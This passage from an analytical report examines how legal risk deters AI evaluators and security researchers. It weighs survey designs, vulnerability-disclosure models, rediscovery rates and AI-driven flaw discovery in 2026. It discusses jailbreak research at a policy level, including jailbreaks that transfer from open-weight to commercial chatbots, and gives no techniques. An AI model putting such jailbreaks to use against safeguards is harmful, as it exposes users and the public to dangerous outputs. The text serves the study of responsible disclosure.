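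### Abandoned projects and lost research

Even a perfect count of deterred projects would measure only gross deterrence, the number of projects that fear stopped or changed. The net loss is the difference between the research that would exist without the fear and the research that exists.

In a hypothetical survey, 100 evaluators truthfully report that fear of a ban affected their plan to test a commercial chatbot. Ten ran the test and published anonymously, 40 tested an open-weight model instead, and 50 gave up, but other people later ran 20 of those 50 tests. The survey would count 100 affected plans, but only 30 tests have no replacement. For someone who wants to know whether the commercial chatbot is safe, the 40 tests of another model are a poor substitute, so the loss is closer to 70. The actual surveys rarely collect the information needed to make these distinctions.

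Researchers may also switch models just to comply with the terms. Davidson and colleagues note that companies' terms may limit which models researchers can use to infer people's emotions, a large area of study. A psychologist who switches models for this reason has fewer models to choose from but may not lose any findings.

When a researcher is deterred from a study, others are probably most likely to do it if the question is obvious. If one evaluator decides not to check whether a popular chatbot gives out bomb recipes, somebody else very likely will. An unusual idea that only one person has had is harder to replace. If Penney is right that chilling effects work mainly through conformity, the number of papers could stay the same while their topics became more alike, and a count of papers would show no net loss.

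The net loss of research can also exceed the number of abandoned projects a survey counts. If an evaluator leaves the field and never runs another study, the survey might record at most one abandoned project.

Restrictions may also make some useful activity possible. For a 2019 article, Danielle Citron and Penney surveyed nearly 1,300 U.S. adults about a law against online harassment. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement* reports that most said the law would have no effect on them or would make them more likely to speak, and that women in particular felt encouraged. A survey that measured only whether people would speak less would have missed this. AI companies could similarly argue that if they couldn't ban abusive users, they would release fewer models and leave evaluators with less to test. Nobody seems to have tested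 that argument, and it doesn't justify banning good-faith researchers, but it is a reason not to treat every deterred project as a net loss.

### Kendrick's criticism

Some legal scholars doubt that anyone can measure chilling effects well enough to base rules on them. Leslie Kendrick's *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* examines U.S. rules that protect speakers according to what they knew or intended, such as the actual malice rule for libel. The usual defense of these rules is that without them, fear would stop people from saying true things. Kendrick objects that this defense relies on predicting what speakers would do under a different law, and that choosing a remedy requires another such prediction. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, quotes her description of the empirical basis of chilling effect theory as "weak" and "flimsy".

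Her point about remedies is a bigger problem for people who want safe harbors. Even if a flawless survey established that terms of service had stopped a third of evaluators from running some test, we would not know whether a promise not to sue would bring those tests back, whether evaluators would also need a promise not to be banned, or whether clearer wording would be enough.

One reply is that weak evidence of an effect does not show that the effect is small. Kendrick accepts this. She does not deny that chilling effects are real, and she thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the fear of them merely because nobody can measure it. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, whom Penney also quotes, describes a dilemma for courts. If they believe everyone who claims to have been deterred, anyone can prove a chilling effect by asserting one, but if they insist on empirical proof, they will often be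 asking for something nobody can produce. This is a reason not to reject self-reports altogether, but it does not help in estimating the size of the effect.

A more ambitious approach is to measure behavior instead of relying on self-reports. In the 2016 article, Penney studied traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects that might make readers worry about their privacy, before and after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. He used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the earlier data and tests whether the level or slope changes at a known date. Traffic fell immediately, and the longer trend also changed. This method does not show why any particular reader stayed away, and other news may have affected traffic to the same articles.

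*Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) separates deterrence from a law's intended effect. It compares abortion rates across U.S. states over more than two decades, during which some states banned late-term abortions. Without a chilling effect, such a ban should leave the number of abortions just before the cutoff unchanged, or even increase it as some women acted sooner. But abortions also fell in roughly the month of pregnancy before the cutoff, when they were still legal. The fall remained after controlling for public opinion and the number of providers. Abortions did not fall in this way after failed attempts to pass such laws, so publicity alone is an unlikely explanation.

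These studies show that legal risk can deter lawful behavior and that researchers can sometimes measure this effect, but not that the effect is always large. Suneal Bedi, a business law scholar whose work is the subject of ThinkND's *Not the (Speech) Chilling Effect We Think*, used text analysis to study how social media speech restrictions affect what people write. He found little or no effect on content and at most a subtle change in style or tone.

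Kendrick's criticism is therefore still largely right for AI evaluators, on both the size of the effect and the remedy. Wikipedia had traffic data and the states had abortion statistics, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the tests evaluators decided not to run. Canes-Wrone and Dorf studied abortion rather than speech partly because they could find no data on how much people said before and after a restriction.

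### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question. Surveyors randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I broke a company's terms to test its model this year." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, the estimate is 30%.

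This privacy greatly reduces precision, as Blair and colleagues emphasize. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, 110 respondents give a margin of error of about 37 percentage points, compared with about 9 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take roughly 1,900 respondents, and it is doubtful that anyone could recruit that many AI evaluators. *Handle with care*, which examines the method in a survey of academics about misconduct, cites earlier findings that such techniques require more mental effort and can produce both false positives and false negatives.

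List experiments are probably better suited to studying rule-breaking than deterrence. An evaluator has a reason to hide a jailbreak, or having taken money to keep a flaw secret, but much less reason to hide having obeyed the terms. The method also can't stop a campaigner from exaggerating, because anyone who wants a higher estimate can add one to the number of items they say apply to them.

### Scenarios with randomized terms

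Hypothetical scenarios measure how people expect to respond to a particular rule. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, described several situations to 1,212 internet users. Seventy-five percent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online if they personally received a legal notice about something they had posted. Sixty-two percent said the same of government surveillance. If evaluators respond similarly, a warning email from an AI company may deter them more than a clause that applies to everyone.

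In both this study and the newspaper survey, each person judged several rules, so respondents could see what differed between them and may have exaggerated the contrast to seem consistent or helpful. In a survey of AI evaluators, it would be better to give everyone the same proposed study but assign the company's terms at random. One quarter would read a promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers, one quarter only the promise not to sue, one quarter only the promise not to ban, and one quarter no promise. Everyone would then say whether they would run the study as planned, narrow it, move it to another model or drop it.

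This design would answer part of Kendrick's objection about remedies because it compares them directly. It would also show whether a second promise adds anything once a company has made the first, which the decision rule given earlier does not settle. With 800 respondents, the margin of error for the effect of either promise would be about 7 percentage points.

Randomization makes the four groups comparable, but the volunteers may still differ from the people who ignored the invitation. The answers are also only predictions. Renas and colleagues considered whether editors could know in advance what they would do under a new libel rule, and an evaluator who accepts a hypothetical ban might feel differently about losing a real account. The results would be more reliable for ranking the remedies than for predicting how many studies each would bring back.

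### Panels before and after a change

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so respondents report recent plans rather than recalling a whole career. Researchers could ask evaluators every six months which tests they had planned, run, changed or dropped. If one company then introduced a safe harbor, researchers could compare evaluators who mainly test its models with those who mainly test other companies' models. They would also notice when someone left the field, and could ask why.

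The panel would have to start before anyone knew which policy would change, because nobody can reconstruct an evaluator's discarded plans afterward. Studies of online speech can often reconstruct the earlier period from old posts. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), for example, examines online discussion around Hong Kong's National Security Law and cites earlier work on how Turkish users changed their tweeting after the 2016 coup attempt.

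Other things will change at the same time as the policy, which is why Renas and colleagues preferred scenarios to a comparison over 22 years. Six months leaves less time for such changes, but several new AI models may still be released in that period.

An easier way to measure deterrence is to compare people under different rules. In the 2025 Ithaka S+R survey, 20% of all respondents said they had avoided research topics because of state laws and policies, as did 29% of those in states with laws on "divisive concepts", which mostly concern race and sex. The rate in the other states must be below 20%, and the gap between the two groups is a better guide to the effect of these laws than the 29% alone. The comparison would be weaker for AI, because evaluators choose which company's model to test, and the most nervous may choose the company that offers the best protection.

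### A register of abandoned projects

A confidential register would record studies as researchers gave them up. Evaluators would enter each study when they first planned it, with the target, method and date, and later note whether they had finished, changed or dropped it, and why. They would need to enter every study, including the ones that go well, because a list of 200 abandoned projects would not show whether those were half of all planned studies or 2%.

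Such a register could also help estimate the net loss of research. A year later, its staff could check whether the researcher had tested something else or whether another person had published the same test. They could ask the company, without identifying the researcher, whether it would have permitted the study. In 2024, the Copyright Office wanted specific examples of lost research, and a register could supply examples recorded before any campaign for reform.

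Participation in the register would still be voluntary, and the careful record-keepers who take part may differ from other researchers. Researchers would also drop many ideas before writing them down. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because an entry could amount to a signed plan to break a company's terms, and a court might order the register's operators to hand it over. The operators could reduce this risk by storing names separately or not at all, but without names they could not ask researchers what happened next.

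## Whether unpublished findings are a meaningful loss

Even an exact count of withheld findings would not measure the harm done by withholding them, because some would have led a company to fix a serious flaw within days, while others would have repeated what a dozen papers had already described.

### What a withheld finding costs

When a researcher withholds a finding, the company may fix the flaw later or never. Other researchers may spend months finding it again. The public knows less about the products it uses, and the company faces less pressure to act because outsiders can't complain about a flaw they don't know about.

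Private reporting avoids much of the first loss, but the others remain. When a researcher tells nobody, all of these losses occur, so counting both cases as "unpublished" findings is misleading. Few researchers in the NTIA survey said they usually kept flaws to themselves, so most unpublished software flaws have probably reached someone who can fix them. No similar figure exists for AI evaluators, and Boucher had no private channel.

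Private reports may not be enough, however. Schneier argues in *Debating Full Disclosure* that companies will not spend time and money fixing secret flaws, and that attackers can find those flaws on their own.

### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested whether public disclosure leads companies to patch flaws, using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a U.S. center that coordinates reports of flaws. Disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If that still holds, a researcher who is too frightened to publish might leave users exposed for about an extra month, even if the company knows about the flaw.

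The data are old, from 2001 to 2003, and interpretations of them differ. The blog Shape of Code (2016) replotted them and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes companies respond faster. Arjun (2012), a doctoral thesis, concluded that responsible disclosure, in which the company is told before the public, influences response times more effectively than immediate full disclosure.

Publication can also help attackers. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 exploited flaws. When someone published working exploit code before a patch existed, attackers got a head start and companies showed no greater urgency.

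These results are compatible if companies respond mainly to the prospect of publication. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the software industry's convention is to disclose a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Such a deadline gives the company time to act and a reason to do so. But a researcher who fears being sued for publishing cannot credibly set one, so legal risk may weaken private reports as well as public ones.

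### Rescorla's case for keeping quiet

The strongest doubts about disclosure come from the security researcher Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005). An announcement tells every attacker about the flaw, and many users are slow to install the patch. Silence does harm only if an attacker finds the flaw independently. Let p be the chance of that, Cpriv the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know, and Cpub the cost of attacks after the announcement. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

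p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub.

Suppose that attacks after a flaw is announced would do 100 units of harm, and secret attacks beforehand would do 25. Disclosing the flaw does 100 units of harm for certain. Staying silent does 125 units if someone else rediscovers the flaw, because both kinds of attack then occur, and none if no one does. Silence therefore does less expected harm unless the chance of rediscovery is above 80%.

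Rescorla used a U.S. government index of software flaws to estimate the chance that an attacker would come across a particular flaw. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, they should find fewer in a given version of a program as it ages. The number they found did not decline significantly in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Among flaws grouped by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear fall. If the supply is practically unlimited, an attacker is very unlikely to come across any particular flaw.

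Rescorla also tried assumptions that favored disclosure, including that attackers would eventually find every flaw. Even then, keeping a flaw secret would postpone the damage. Disclosure would be worthwhile only if attacks did 12% to 52% more damage when attackers found the flaw first, depending on how heavily one discounts future damage. Rescorla thought even 12% was unlikely, because secret attacks tend to be discovered fairly quickly.

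Critics disputed the data and the model. When Rescorla defended the paper on a mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon replied that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. In a later dissertation, Ozment found that the rate of discovery was falling in the OpenBSD operating system and reported strong anecdotal evidence that independent rediscovery occurs. On another list, Franz objected to averaging because one major exploit may cost as much as thousands of minor ones.

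Ariel Waissbein raised a different objection in the exchange with Rescorla, arguing that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and develops general solutions. Rescorla's calculation counts only attacks, so it leaves this benefit out. His paper does exempt research into new classes of flaw, which may well be worthwhile, and acknowledges that fixing flaws without announcing them could change the result. The paper is therefore a poor argument for withholding a flaw from a company that could quietly fix it.

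### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery more directly. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined a private collection of zero-day flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of them after a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 mostly severe flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, an encryption library. A second party had independently reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

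An earlier version of the Harvard study gave a range of 15% to 20%, which Schneier (2017) publicized that July in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. The team lowered the range in October after discovering that some of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's automated testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

The two studies' results differ mainly because they measured different things in different sets of flaws. RAND's collection came from a group whose exploits resembled those a government might hold, and RAND measured how often the public found the same flaws. Such a group has reason to choose flaws that others will miss. Herr and colleagues counted every case in which two independent parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker, even if one of them was the maker's own staff. Flaws that people report are probably easier to find on average,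 and one report can draw attention to the affected part of a program.

Both estimates are uncertain. RAND had data on only 207 flaws, and accurate dates for about 127 of them. Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only until the maker released a patch, since few people report a flaw after that. Their count also misses criminals who found a flaw and kept it secret. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* thought exploits last about a year on average, while RAND estimated nearly seven years.

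A simple formula converts a yearly rate into a waiting time. If the chance of rediscovery is r in every year, the chance that a flaw remains undiscovered after t years is (1 − r)^t. Setting this to one-half gives the median wait:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r).

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Basis | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Approximately RAND's rate | 11 years |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 5 years |
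| 15% | Low end of their withdrawn estimate | 4 years |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 3 years |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 1 year |

The chance of rediscovery isn't constant. At a constant 5.7% a year, outsiders would have found 56% of RAND's flaws after 14 years, but CyberScoop reports that they had found only 40%. In the Chrome and Android data, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Both patterns would arise if some flaws were easy to find and others very hard.

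Suppose that 20 of 100 flaws are easy to find, each with a 50% chance of rediscovery per year, and the other 80 are hard, each with a 1% chance. About 11 will turn up in the first year, so the formula predicts that half will have turned up after six years. The true number would be about 24, including nearly all of the easy ones, and it would take 47 years to reach 50. An average rate overstates the wait for an easy flaw and greatly understates it for a hard one.

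Two arguments that withholding a flaw does little harm conflict unless defenders are much more likely than attackers to find it. One is that somebody else will soon find the flaw, and the other is that no attacker is likely to. If rediscovery is common, others soon supply the missing knowledge, but users are in more danger until they do. If it is rare, attackers are less of a threat, but the public may wait decades to learn what the researcher knew.

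### What AI discovery changed in 2026

AI models have made software flaws much easier to find. On one academic benchmark, the share of flaws they found rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

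Repairs took much longer. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers and that they had patched 75. It noted that much of the 90-day period remained and that its count probably missed some patches. But it also described maintainers as overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

By November 2, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws of all severities, according to the company's disclosure dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives only 217 fixes. Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger,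 while the figure of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied to a report.

When thousands of reports are already waiting, one more average report may make little difference, but a well-checked report is more useful. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted service that verifies each flaw before reporting it, and says that 80% of its 120 findings have led to fixes. The sample is small and Cornelißen has an interest in the result, but the claim is consistent with the experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's lead developer spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and ended up with one low-severity flaw. A skilled researcher who stays silent may therefore deprive maintainers of the reports they find most useful.

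Duplicate reports have also become much more common in some places. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that reports had risen from two or three a week to five or ten a day, most of them correct. He said that two people now found the same bug every day, which had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication", and new kernel documentation noted that several researchers often find the same bug on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The project now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware.

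Anthropic's ledger is harder to interpret. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November, or 4.4% of all candidates and roughly 23% of the 7,349 that Anthropic had made public. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, takes this to mean that other people are finding the flaws first. It describes at least one such case, an OpenSSL flaw that a team called AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. But neither percentage is a yearly rediscovery rate, and because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, the jump may partly reflect when staff labeled the duplicates.

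There is also evidence in the other direction. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo had three AI models examine the same open-source code. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Only one was found by all three models, while 20 were found by two models and 100 by just one.

The Linux reports and Echo's test can both be right, because Torvalds was describing many people running the same tools on the same code, while Echo compared different models. When a popular model finds a flaw in popular software, someone else may typically find it within days, so a researcher who withholds it deprives the public of little. A flaw that took an unusual tool or original human work to find could still remain hidden for years. Nobody appears to have published a new yearly rediscovery rate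 for software in general.

AI discovery of flaws also weakens Rescorla's argument for silence. As p, the probability that someone else will find the flaw, approaches 1, disclosure becomes less harmful than silence if secret attacks do any harm. Silence can still postpone the damage, but that benefit is small if attackers will find the flaw within weeks. Easier discovery thus shortens the time for which a withheld flaw matters but makes it more dangerous during that time.

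### Whether another jailbreak paper is worth writing

Javier Rando's essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) makes the best-known argument that unpublished findings about AI models are a small loss. Rando thinks most jailbreak papers look alike and no longer help researchers understand the security of language models. He compares them to the competition among research groups for higher scores on ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures. He wants researchers to avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason, and to look for new kinds of security flaws instead.

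If Rando is right, counting missing papers greatly overstates the loss. Suppose fear of account bans stopped 50 jailbreak papers last year, and 45 of them would have been minor variations on published work. The field would have lost five useful papers, and researchers might have spent the time saved on the other 45 on something better.

However, Rando wants researchers to choose projects by their value, whereas account bans deter whoever has the most to lose, and that person may have had one of the five good ideas. Rando also acknowledges that researchers find it hard to judge the impact of their own work and are likely to think their paper is the exception. A researcher who fears a ban could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a valuable idea as not worth the trouble.

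A paper can also be useful without being original. If a company announces that it has strengthened a model's safeguards, an evaluator can repeat an old test to check whether that is true. The result may interest few academics, but it matters to a hospital or school deciding whether to buy the product.

### How flaws in AI models differ from software flaws

A software flaw usually has an identifiable cause in the code, and a correct patch removes it from every copy that users update, but a jailbreak often has no single faulty line to correct. The company can train the model to refuse, or add a filter, but neither guarantees that a differently worded request will fail. This makes it hard to tell when a company has fixed a flaw, or whether two evaluators have found the same one. Nobody appears to have measured a rediscovery rate for AI models, and the 2017 figures can't safely be used instead.

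Several models can also share the same flaw. For example, the jailbreaks that Zou, Wang and colleagues developed on open-weight models also worked on commercial chatbots. An evaluator who reports such a flaw privately to one company may leave its competitors unaware of it. Publication reaches all of them, along with anyone running an open-weight model, but it also reaches attackers. An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both private reporting and publication by telling all the affected companies before publishing, if each has a channel for reports.

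Rescorla's worry about slow patching applies less to a hosted model, because the company can update it on its own servers for every user at once. If the fix works, publication afterward does little harm. Open-weight models are closer to the software Rescorla studied, or worse, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. When a flaw is hard to fix, a published jailbreak may remain useful to attackers for a long time.

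Many findings about AI models give attackers little or nothing to use. Examples include a finding that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to patients who write in broken English, or a test showing that a safeguard holds. In Rescorla's terms, Cpub is close to zero for such findings, so the argument for silence does not apply to them. Fear of breaking a usage policy could still suppress them if evaluators had to send forbidden prompts to get the results.

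A flaw in a program that people will use for ten years is still worth reporting after six months. But companies replace AI models so often that a delayed warning about a chatbot may come too late for anyone who relied on that chatbot. Researchers could still learn from the warning if the same weakness reappears.

### Average findings or the most sensitive ones

The size of the loss depends heavily on which findings are missing. Suppose that 100 findings include 95 worth 1 each and five worth 40 each, for a total of 295. If fear suppresses five findings, the public loses less than 2% of the value if they are all ordinary ones, but 68% if they are the five important ones.

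The losses may be concentrated among sensitive findings. Longpre and colleagues suggested that evaluators may choose milder tests. Companies also have more reason to threaten researchers whose results are more embarrassing. Other researchers also seem less likely to duplicate the most serious findings. Bugcrowd's internal data, cited by Herr and colleagues, show duplicate reports for 16.9% of flaws in the highest of five severity tiers, compared with 28.1% in the second and 25.8% in the third.

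This evidence is not conclusive. Bugcrowd's figures concern software and describe testers whom companies had invited. Some researchers who find something serious become more determined to report it, as several of Park and Thomas's participants did. The risk of a penalty may also deter casual testers, whose work is probably less valuable on average. No study compares the importance of the AI research that evaluators dropped with that of the research they completed.

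Immediate publication is hardest to defend for the most sensitive findings. If an evaluator finds a way to get dangerous biological instructions from a model, the company needs the details, while the public mainly needs to know that the safeguard failed and whether the company has repaired it. The finding keeps most of its value if the evaluator can report it to the company without fear of a ban and publish a general account later. The loss is greatest when the evaluator is too afraid to tell even the company.
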